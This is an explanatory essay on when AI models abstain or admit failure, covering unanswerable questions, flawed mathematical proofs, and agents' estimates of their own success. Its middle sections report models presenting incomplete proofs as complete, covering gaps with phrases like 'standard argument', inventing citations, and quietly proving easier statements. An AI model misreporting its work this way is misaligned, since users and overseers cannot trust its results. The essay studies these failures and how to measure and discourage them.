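Tsvilodub and colleagues tested how people handle such questions. They recruited 126 participants and analysed the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw six questions on school-level mathematics and common sense. For each one, they pressed a button to say whether it had a definite answer, then typed either the answer or what was missing. The instructions warned that some questions had no definite answer, and two examples showed how to respond.

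People recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though they were better at recognising answerable ones. They spent about the same time on both kinds, but on the mathematics problems they were, if anything, slightly quicker when the problem was unanswerable, as would be expected if they stopped once they saw that it couldn't be answered.

The researchers then gave questions from the same two benchmarks to seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to stop as soon as they noticed. All seven abstained less reliably than people. Their reasoning on unanswerable questions was at least as long as on answerable ones, and the researchers estimated an 85% probability that it was longer. Ordinary versions of the same models showed no such difference in length and abstained better. The researchers attribute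 these differences between the versions to the reasoning training.

The models noted the missing information within about the first quarter of the chain, so a 40-sentence chain would continue for about 30 more sentences after that. We can't infer from the human study how long a model should reason, because response time and text length are different quantities. But the study does show that deciding not to answer doesn't have to take extra work.

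### A reward for stopping at the gap

Tsvilodub and colleagues used this observation to design a reward called SURE. Another language model finds the first sentence in the reasoning chain that mentions missing information. If that is sentence k of n, the share of the chain after it is (n − k)/n. The reward is 0.5, plus 0.5 for a correct response, minus half that share. A correct response is the right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one.

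Suppose the model mentions the missing number in sentence 10 of its reasoning on the bakery problem. If it continues to sentence 40 and then abstains, it scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it scores about 0.92. If it continues to sentence 40 and answers €240, it scores 0.125.

A weakness of the formula is that a model that is going to guess scores higher if it leaves its doubt out of the chain. A model that answers €240 without ever mentioning the gap earns 0.5, because there is no sentence k and so no deduction. The researchers did check whether models would mention the gap later to shrink the deduction, and found that the first mention stayed where it was in the 4B models and moved earlier in the 8B model.

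They trained three 4B models and one 8B model on about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Abstention rose by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning chains became 44% shorter. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward for correctness alone and with a reward for correctness minus a length penalty. The table gives the average chain length across the four models and the 4B models' results on *AbstentionBench*, excluding its subjective and false-premise questions.

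| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Correct abstention | Accuracy when answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | 69% | 72% |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | 85% | 69% |
| Correctness and length penalty | 243 | 275 | 84% | 64% |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | 77% | 72% |

The models trained on correctness alone abstained more often than those trained with SURE, and their reasoning was almost as long as before. Shorter reasoning was therefore not necessary for better abstention. All three rewards were used with a large share of unanswerable questions, on which abstaining counted as correct. SURE cut the text by nearly half without lowering accuracy on these questions, whereas the plain length penalty lowered it by 8 points. Over both benchmarks and all four models, however, SURE lost about 3 points of accuracy.

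SURE also did better than a method from Liu and colleagues that doesn't retrain the model. Their method uses classifiers trained to detect unanswerable questions from the model's activations, then halts the reasoning and prompts the model to abstain. On Qwen3-4B, both methods abstained on about 80% of unanswerable questions, but the classifier method also abstained on 33.3% of answerable ones, compared with 18.4% for SURE. Without either method, the model already abstained on 79.4% of unanswerable questions when given the same prompt, so neither method had much room to improve that rate.

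### Where longer reasoning can supply evidence

In mathematics, logic and code, the evidence of whether a question can be answered is in the question itself, and more reasoning can extract more of it, including proof that there is no answer. Suppose the bakery problem doesn't give the number of cakes but says that cakes brought in twice as much as loaves. The answer is then 120 + 240 = €360, but a model needs a few more lines of reasoning to see that the missing number doesn't matter. Or suppose the problem gives total takings of €250 and asks how many cakes the bakery sold. A model has to do the sum to notice that this version contradicts itself, because subtracting €120 for the loaves leaves €130, which is not a multiple of the €12 price of a cake.

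Reasoning can also help a model recall facts that it learned in training but can't immediately produce. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning lets models give answers to simple factual questions that they otherwise almost never give, even though there is nothing to work out. They also found that when a model invents an intermediate fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that in models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but did not give directly, and only 5–15% of the facts it had not stored.

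Zhao and colleagues prove that longer reasoning cannot raise a model's accuracy above a fixed limit on facts that nobody could infer from other knowledge, such as a stranger's birthday. A model's reasoning comes entirely from the question and the trained model, so it cannot contain more information about the answer than they do. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely answers. Picking one out takes 10 bits of information, because 2^10 = 1,024. If training left the model with I bits about the answer, its accuracy can be at most (I + 1)/10, however long it reasons. The limit is 50% with 4 bits and 10% with none, although a model with no information would actually be right only about once in a thousand attempts.

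The theorem concerns accuracy and doesn't predict whether a model will abstain, but it implies a minimum error rate that rises as the model answers more questions. If accuracy can't exceed 10%, a model that answers 20% of such questions gets at least 10% of all the questions wrong, and one that answers 60% gets at least 50% wrong. Real facts are seldom this arbitrary, since a name may hint at a nationality or a century, so the limit is strictest for the most obscure questions.

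Information that a model lacks has to come from an outside source, which is the user in the original bakery problem and may be a search engine when the model needs a fact. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find information. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

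## Flawed proofs presented as complete

Mathematical problems usually contain all the information needed to solve them, and longer reasoning can help a model find a solution. Sometimes the model finds only a partial solution, and must then either report that it is incomplete or present a flawed proof as complete.

Someone who asks for a proof wants the argument itself, so a true conclusion is not enough. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* that a single flawed inference can invalidate a proof, whereas a numerical answer can hide errors in the reasoning behind it. Confidence in each step doesn't guarantee a sound proof, since 50 steps that each have an independent 99% chance of being sound will all be sound only about 60% of the time.

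A user might ask a model to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. The formula gives primes from n = 0 to n = 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A model that checks only the first forty cases and writes that the pattern continues has presented a wrong guess as a proof. If it had written "checked from 0 to 39, general case not proved", its answer would have been accurate, and the user might have tried 40 next.

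In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced an internal model's results on a large set of problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

### Missed errors and hidden gaps

A model may present a flawed proof as complete because it believes a false step is correct, or because it notices that it can't justify a step and covers the gap with a phrase such as "by a standard argument". The finished proofs can look identical, but the first problem calls for better checking, while the second calls for an incentive to disclose gaps, which rewarding only correct answers doesn't provide.

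The chain of thought can sometimes show whether a model hid a gap in its proof or failed to notice it. If the model writes there that it can't prove a bound, then describes the bound as standard in its final proof, it hid the gap. If the chain of thought never mentions the gap, the model may still have noticed it, because models don't write down everything that affects their output.

Researchers can also show the model the doubtful step by itself and ask whether it follows. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) did this with 24 models in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, using logic proofs that a program can check. The models often wrote faulty steps that they rejected when shown them alone. They could have caught these errors, but they may not have applied that ability while writing. If a model also accepts the step in isolation, it probably believes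 the step is valid and is unlikely to be concealing a flaw.

The position of vague wording in a proof is weaker evidence that a model noticed a gap. *QED* (An, Ye et al., 2026) tested coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on research-level proofs. The agents often recognised what they had to prove, then wrote "clearly" or "it is straightforward to verify" at the hardest step, while spelling out routine steps at length. Ordinary carelessness would leave vague passages throughout a proof, so this pattern suggests that the models had some sign of which step was difficult. But published papers also use such phrases to skip steps, and a model that learned from them may do the same without noticing a gap.

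A cleaner experiment would change only what the model gains by admitting a gap. If admissions then rose mainly in flawed proofs, the model must have had some usable sign that those proofs were flawed.

### Competition proofs in 2025

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model tried each problem four times, and experienced olympiad competitors graded each proof out of 7. The best model, the May version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven models averaged 2 points or less.

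The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The researchers name only two exceptions, both attempts at problem 2 in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could not produce a rigorous solution. The researchers note that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem.

Some of the errors looked like habits from training on final answers. In problem 5, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfies the condition, then gave only 2 as its final answer. Other models checked small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general, as in the primes example. o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial.

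The test gave the models little reason to admit gaps in their proofs. The prompt asked for comprehensive and detailed proofs, and the graders gave partial credit for progress, so a model could score as high by hiding a gap as by admitting it. The instructions may therefore explain part of the result.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger sample of 5,062 proofs by six models on 1,010 competition problems, which 13 experts marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers analysed more than 1,700 wrong solutions and found that the model admitted failure in 114, or about 7%. All but five of those admissions came from o3.

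Even o3 was more likely to submit a wrong proof than to admit that it had none, and it often reached right answers by unsound arguments. When the researchers required a valid proof as well as a right answer, o3's accuracy fell by almost 30%, compared with 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hardly ever admitted failure. A model's willingness to admit failure therefore needs to be tested separately from its care in writing proofs.

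*BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models will try to prove false statements. It starts from advanced competition theorems. A language model altered each theorem into a plausible false statement, and an expert verified the altered version. A judge model then sorted the responses into four categories, ranging from attempting to prove the false statement to disproving it and reconstructing the original theorem. Any "proof" of a false statement must contain at least one bad step. Models accepted the false statements more often when they struggled to solve the original problem, which suggests that in many cases they missed the error because they lacked the mathematics to recognize it.

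### Research problems in 2026

Models have improved greatly since then, and researchers have moved on to harder problems. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues contributed ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. Each had an unpublished proof of about five pages or less. The team gave GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think one attempt at many of the questions, with no follow-up, and the models struggled with many of them. The Sociable, a news site, reports that the models confidently gave proofs for all ten and that only two were correct.

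Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, used the mathematicians' comments to sort these failures into four kinds. Some models invented citations, and some slipped in an unproved premise. Others solved an easier problem than the one posed without mentioning the change. Still others proved that a construction works near each point without checking that the local pieces fit together.

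Their main example of a slipped-in premise concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution over random fields in three dimensions that comes from quantum field theory. Suppose one adds the same smooth, non-zero function to every field. The question is whether the original and shifted distributions agree about which events have probability zero. They do not. The model reached the opposite answer in three steps:

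1. The Φ⁴₃ measure agrees with a simpler distribution, the Gaussian free field, about which events have probability zero.
2. Shifting the Gaussian free field by a smooth function doesn't change which events have probability zero.
3. So shifting the Φ⁴₃ measure doesn't either.

The first step is false in three dimensions, which is why the question is hard. The model gave no derivation or reference for it and called it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The second step is true and the third follows from the first two, so a reader who trusts that description will find nothing wrong in the rest.

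Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then generated eight proofs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker 2025 model, on three of the ten questions. One of the three proofs about the Φ⁴₃ measure repeated the false premise almost word for word. When different models make the same false claim, a shared mistaken belief explains it more naturally than each model noticing a gap and hiding it, although they may simply have taken the same tempting shortcut.

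The researchers read all eight proofs and found in each at least one unjustified claim on which the argument depended. A program that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and passed each hit to a judge model caught only four of the eight. The other four applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions fail, without using any such phrase. The program that checked citations confirmed no fabricated ones, so access to the literature would probably not have prevented these errors. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the questions partly because this failure had already appeared on them.

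A wrong proof can also convince experts, at least for a while. OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at the same ten problems in *first proof submissions*. The company judged that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It first thought the proof for problem 2 was probably right too, but changed its mind after seeing the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a more formal test in June 2026, with four systems, ten new problems and about 30 expert referees. The systems submitted 39 of a possible 40 solutions, and a technical fault caused the missing one, so no system chose to abstain. On a problem in metric geometry, all four submitted solutions although none had made substantial progress. Seven of the ten problems received at least one correct or nearly correct solution. Like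 An and colleagues, the referees repeatedly found solutions that were meticulous in the routine parts but, at the hardest steps, appealed to "standard arguments" or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result.

### A penalty for wrong proofs

First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for its third batch, in October 2026, so that submitting nothing would score higher than submitting a wrong proof. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a problem with no submission scored 0. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives each system's number of correct solutions, counting a score of 0.5 or more as correct. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the systems and the problems with no submission.

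| System | Underlying models | Correct | Submitted but not correct | Not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Only Siege, which Anthropic supplied, abstained on any problem. The other four systems submitted proofs for every problem, and half of those 40 proofs were not correct. Some may have acknowledged a gap, but submitting them still risked a negative score.

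Siege probably scored higher by withholding five proofs. If every submission scored either 1 or −1, submitting those five would have raised its total only if at least three were correct. Of the five proofs it did submit, three were correct (60%), compared with 70% for GPT-6 Astra, which submitted everything. The two systems use different models, so this comparison doesn't show how well Siege chose which proofs to withhold. That would require grading the withheld proofs.

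OpenAI's October release gives even less information about the model's candour, although it includes results on some of the most important open problems in mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that only ten of the published proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the 3,600 or so problems without a published proof, outsiders can't tell whether the model said it had failed or wrote flawed proofs that OpenAI filtered out. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao on this reporting bias: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

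### Checking by another model

A second model can check a proof for errors before a person reads it, but models are unreliable at checking their own work. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge proofs written by all four, and three were least accurate on their own. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly and did better on every other model's proofs. An and colleagues found that a fresh call to the same model, with no access to the earlier reasoning, still missed subtle flaws because the verifier shared the prover's tendencies. Guo and colleagues tested 2025 models and found that telling a model which kinds of mistake to look for in its own reasoning did not solve the problem either.

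When correct proofs are rare, many of the proofs that even an accurate verifier accepts can be flawed. Suppose a verifier correctly judges 90% of correct proofs and 90% of flawed ones, roughly the accuracy that Dekoninck and colleagues measured for GPT-5. If 10 of 100 proofs are correct, it accepts 9 of those and 9 of the 90 flawed ones, so half of the proofs it accepts are flawed. Correct proofs are rarest for research problems, where readers also find errors hardest to spot.

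An and colleagues therefore made their verifier much stricter. It receives the problem and the finished proof, but none of the prover's reasoning. It compares the problem statement word by word with the original, checks each citation against its source, and only then examines the argument. The prover also has to label the most original step, so that the verifier can reject a proof that skims over it.

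With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, the system generated 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17. Experts in each field agreed that all 17 were correct. This suggests that separate, narrowly defined checks can offset much of the bias in self-verification. But even if 16% of accepted proofs were wrong in the long run, a sample of 17 would contain no wrong ones about one time in twenty. The 17 also came from only a handful of problems, so they are weaker evidence than 17 independent successes. A strict verifier may also reject correct proofs, and checking only the accepted ones doesn't show how many.

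Using several different models is another option. ProofCouncil, which draws on models from three companies, solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone in First Proof's third batch. It cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts rather than better checking.

A multi-model system must also record why a verifier rejected a proof. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly declared a problem solved and a known bound improvable. Gemini and GPT verifiers found real errors in the argument, but the Claude verifier returned a technical fault, which the system stored as a rejection. The verdict was still right, but the record showed three rejections based on the argument when there had been only two. If the proof had been correct, the same fault could have counted against it.

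### Room to admit a gap

A prompt can invite a partial answer by asking the model to state exactly what it has proved, list every claim it used without proof, and mark the conclusion as conditional on those claims. A mathematician can use a theorem that depends on one clearly stated lemma, and may know how to prove the lemma. Such a prompt can reveal gaps that the model detected, but not errors that it accepted as correct.

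Admitting a gap also has to score higher on average than hiding it. Suppose a model knows that its proof has a gap but presents the proof as complete. It scores −1 if the grader finds the gap and 1 if the grader misses it. If the grader finds the gap with probability d, the model scores 1 − 2d on average. With a grader who finds 90% of gaps, that average is −0.8, so admitting the gap is better even if it scores 0. With a grader who finds 40%, the average is 0.2, so admitting the gap has to score more than 0.2.

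Training with graders that miss errors teaches models to present flawed proofs as complete. In the olympiad study, o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, whereas human graders gave them 0.9. As with "I don't know", too much credit for admitting a gap discourages attempts, so the credit should depend on how much the partial argument proves.

False statements similarly need to be balanced with true ones. *Euston* (2026) points out that a model can get a perfect score on a benchmark of only false statements by calling everything false. *Euston* trains on pairs of a true statement and a corrupted version of it, and tests on equal numbers of true and false statements, so a model that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

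### Machine-checked proofs

The strongest protection against a flawed proof is to write it in a language such as Lean, whose core program checks every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a proof either compiles or does not, and that relying on this verdict requires no trust in the model. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that stands for a missing proof, and it warns about theorems that rely on one. A model can therefore submit a partial argument with its gaps marked.

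Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark accepts only proofs written in Lean, so a persuasive but incomplete argument gets no credit. It contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026, and a model has to prove or disprove each one. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them and the four other AIs settled none.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the user intended. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. A correct formal version is that for every number N there is a prime p larger than N such that p + 2 is prime. If the writer leaves out "larger than N", the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every N. Lean would accept a one-line proof of that statement, but the proof would be no evidence for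 the conjecture.

Models make similar changes when they write proofs in ordinary prose. An and colleagues saw them strengthen an assumption, weaken a conclusion, or prove a special case and present it as the whole theorem. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee report that, on one of the first ten research questions, a model replaced the polynomials named in the question with better-known related ones. To catch such changes, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which tests ways of checking proofs without Lean, includes a separate check that the statement proved matches the one posed.

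Of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, three proofs had been withdrawn from the collection and another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Confirming a match takes much less reading than checking a proof, since a mathematician needs to read only the formal statement and the definitions behind it. However, the mathematician must know the problem well enough to notice a missing condition.

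## Agents' estimates of their own chance of success

Lean checks a proof immediately, but an agent that repairs software or researches a question often learns much later whether it succeeded, from hidden tests or from the user. Until then, it must base any decision to stop or ask for help on an estimate of its chance of success.

An estimate made before the agent starts can help determine whether it should attempt the task or pass it to a person or a stronger model. One made partway through might show that a run is failing early enough to avoid wasting further work, and one made at the end can show which results a person should check. Each estimate covers the whole task, so it can depend on many actions the agent hasn't taken yet.

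### Right order, wrong level

Suppose an agent completes four of ten coding tasks. It had estimated a 95% chance of success on each of those four and 85% on each of the other six. Its estimates ranked every completed task above every failed one, but they averaged 89%, while its success rate was 40%. If it had estimated 40% for all ten, the average would have matched its success rate, but the estimates would not have distinguished the tasks it completed from the ones it failed.

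Separation, which was used earlier for stated confidence in single answers, is here the share of success-failure pairs in which the success got the higher estimate, with ties counting half. It is 100% for the first set of estimates and 50% for the second. Overconfidence, the average estimate minus the success rate, is 49 points for the first set and zero for the second.

If an agent's estimates are too high or too low overall but rank its chances of success well, they are easy to correct, because past results would show that "85%" from this agent means failure. This correction doesn't work if the ranking is useless.

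### Nine contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Claude was the only family in which more capable models were less overconfident and better at ranking. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for this test, because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its hidden chain of thought before estimating.

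They then offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, which paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result of each contract it accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it would solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

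Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even after it had seen its own failures. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 still learned to accept fewer contracts and earned much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half by the fifth contract. It had not become better at ranking tasks by its chance of success, but it could already do this to some extent, and it started to profit when it declined the tasks it rated lowest. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned about nothing.

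The models' choices mostly followed from their estimates. At each level of accumulated profit, the researchers found the estimate that best separated accepted from declined contracts, and nearly all decisions fell on the expected side of it. Chow's threshold is 50% when the possible gain and loss are equal. The actual thresholds were higher, which implies that the models weighed losses more heavily than gains. A model that is indifferent at 70%, for example, gives a lost dollar 2.3 times the weight of a gained one (0.7/0.3). The prompt may explain some of this caution, since it told the models to decline any contract they were not confident about.

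Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates. They rely partly on the finding that each model's implied value of money rises with its profit, but any threshold strictly between 0% and 100% would always produce this pattern. The consistent thresholds are better evidence, although each model wrote its estimate and decision in the same reply, so the estimate may have influenced the decision. Either way, a model that writes down an inflated estimate tends to act on it, like the overconfident booking agent described earlier.

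### Reviewing finished code

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software changes that average 107 lines across four files. A separate copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. The table shows the average estimates, some calculated from the published gaps.

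| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Estimate on reviewing the result | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the ranking. Between the estimate made before the work and the one made on review, separation went from 62% to 58% for GPT, from 53% to 51% for Gemini and from 64% to 55% for Claude. With 100 tasks, each of these drops could be chance, but separation fell for all three models. The researchers suggest that plausible code reassures a reviewer. In one task, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it would need the exact name of a setting in a browser engine. The estimate rose to 82% after the agent read a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

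Asking the reviewer to look for bugs cut overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. In one example, a failed change added a book identifier to the list of fields that a library website fetches. An ordinary reviewer found the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs traced the field to a later function that left it out of the output, and gave the change a 25% chance.

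Telling a reviewer to look for bugs might simply lower its estimates for all code, which improves calibration whenever estimates are too high. To check whether the reviewers were finding real bugs, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for working and broken code. GPT's fell by 11 points for working code and 12 for broken code, so the instruction to look for bugs added almost no information about which code worked. A simple numerical correction to GPT's ordinary reviews left a calibration error of 1 point, compared with 30 for the bug search. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working code and 16 for broken code, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that these reviewers were finding real faults. However, with only 27 and 22 successes to compare, neither difference is statistically significant.

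These errors are much larger than on single questions, where *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured a calibration error of about 7 points for Claude Opus 4.6. One reason is that a task can fail on any of its parts. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that confidence is reliable for one requirement but not for a whole code change, because a single missed edge case makes the change fail. Small risks add up, so an estimate of 90% may be accurate for each part but far too high for the whole task.

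Agents also judge their success on weak evidence. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests coding agents on software that changes in stages. The agents stopped once their own tests passed, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests. For stages right after a failed one, the figure was 24.5%.

Newer estimates are better but still too high. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared the large open model GLM-5.2 with two 9B models on command-line tasks. Before starting, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while the small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. In 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

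### Doubt in the middle of a task

Barkan and colleagues asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They expected the estimates to improve as the models saw more of each problem, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking solved tasks above failed ones at the end than at the first step. The Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, which helped at first, but their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they were failing. Reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning models, and some did worse. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

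In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence usually fell during the task, but this was no more useful for predicting success. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. It fell by 46 points in runs that succeeded and by 38 in runs that failed, so a larger drop was, if anything, a slight sign of success. The two studies may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for its estimate, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to judge the agent's unfinished work.

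Early estimates of success can mislead in research tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models, from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answer hard questions with a search engine and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, none of the signals they tested, including stated confidence and measures computed from word probabilities, had an average separation above 60%. At 90% of the way, all were still below 70%. The separation for stated confidence then rose to 85% at the last step.

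Li and colleagues' explanation is that agents keep changing direction. They detected at least one change of approach in 87% of the runs on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find information, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. One question asked for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, each combining the clues differently. The fourth search led it to the right man's Wikipedia page, and its confidence rose to 85%. The low estimates applied to search directions that the agent was about to abandon.

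Li and colleagues found estimates more informative in command-line tasks, where separation halfway through the run was between 66% and 78% for three models. Commands change files, so early mistakes are harder to recover from, and the agents changed direction less often. For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the end of the run to use the estimate. Restarting when final confidence was low, with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong, gave higher accuracy than pausing to reflect during the run, and took a similar number of steps.

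### A hard task or a bad attempt

A predictor can separate successes from failures well just by recognising hard tasks, without detecting whether the current attempt is going wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two repair tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that ignored what the agent did and always gave the first task a 90% chance and the second 10% would separate the successes from the failures well, even though it couldn't distinguish between attempts at the same task.

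Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the success is on the easy task and the failure is on the hard one, and the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18, both attempts are at the same task, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. The predictor ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. Its separation is (81 + 9)/100 = 90%, but within either task it is exactly 50%.

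In the researchers' larger data sets, more than 99.9% of the comparisons were between different tasks or different models. When they compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, early predictors reached 50–55% separation. The signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents. In a simulation with a fixed computing budget, stopping unpromising runs early increased the number of tasks solved only once this separation reached roughly 84–93%. Knowing which tasks were hard already helped decide where to spend the budget.

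Some results look more favourable to early prediction. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models and could predict failure from the first round of a text game or a shopping task. In the best case, stopping the runs predicted to fail saved 60% of the generated text while aiming to keep 90% of the successes. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained a small outside monitor on the outcomes of past coding runs, and its separation was about 64% by the fifth tool call. Neither study compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, so differences in task difficulty may account for much of the signal. Early warnings can still save money, but they may not mean that the agent has just made a mistake.

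### Training the estimates on final outcomes

Developers can train an agent to estimate its chance of success by scoring its estimates against the outcome of each attempt. Hathidara (2026) did this in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The agent made six attempts at each task and stated its chance of eventual success with every action. The reward for each estimate was 1 minus its Brier penalty, so a stated 30% earned 0.91 if the attempt failed and 0.51 if it succeeded. The agent also earned a separate reward for completing the task, so it had no reason to fail on purpose, and its success rate stayed at about 20%.

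Across four versions of the reward, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from learning that success was rare. The average estimate fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so always estimating 6% would have given almost no calibration error.

Training also improved the ranking. On the first three steps, separation rose from 69% before training to 74–79% after. Of the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, 56–66% came from successful attempts, up from 49%.

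When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, however, separation was 61% before training and between 59% and 66% afterwards, with no reliable gain. This is because the reward pushes confidence down from the first step if all six attempts at a task fail, whatever the agent did in each one. Only groups with mixed results can teach it to recognise a bad attempt. The test was also small, with 15 to 20 tasks that had both successes and failures. In a second game, TextWorld, training improved separation during the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

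### "Ask when confidence is below 60%"

Chow's rule gives a confidence threshold of 60% for a task where a mistake does one and a half times as much harm as a success does good. A developer who writes this rule into an agent's instructions is assuming that the agent succeeds at about 60% of the tasks it gives a 60% chance of success.

Suppose an agent gave 60 of 100 past tasks a 90% chance of success and completed 42 of them, and gave the other 40 a 70% chance and completed 12. The rule for asking for help would never have triggered, although 46 tasks failed. If the estimates were corrected to the observed success rates of 70% and 30%, the agent would ask about the second group, where 28 tasks failed, but not about the first, where 18 failed. If both groups had succeeded 54% of the time, the corrected estimate would be 54% for every task and the agent would always ask.

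The correction holds only for similar work. Suvarna and colleagues found that on the harder of their two benchmarks, models' predicted success rates fell by less than their actual success rates. The StopLoss monitor's developers set its threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs, but it stopped 28% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro.

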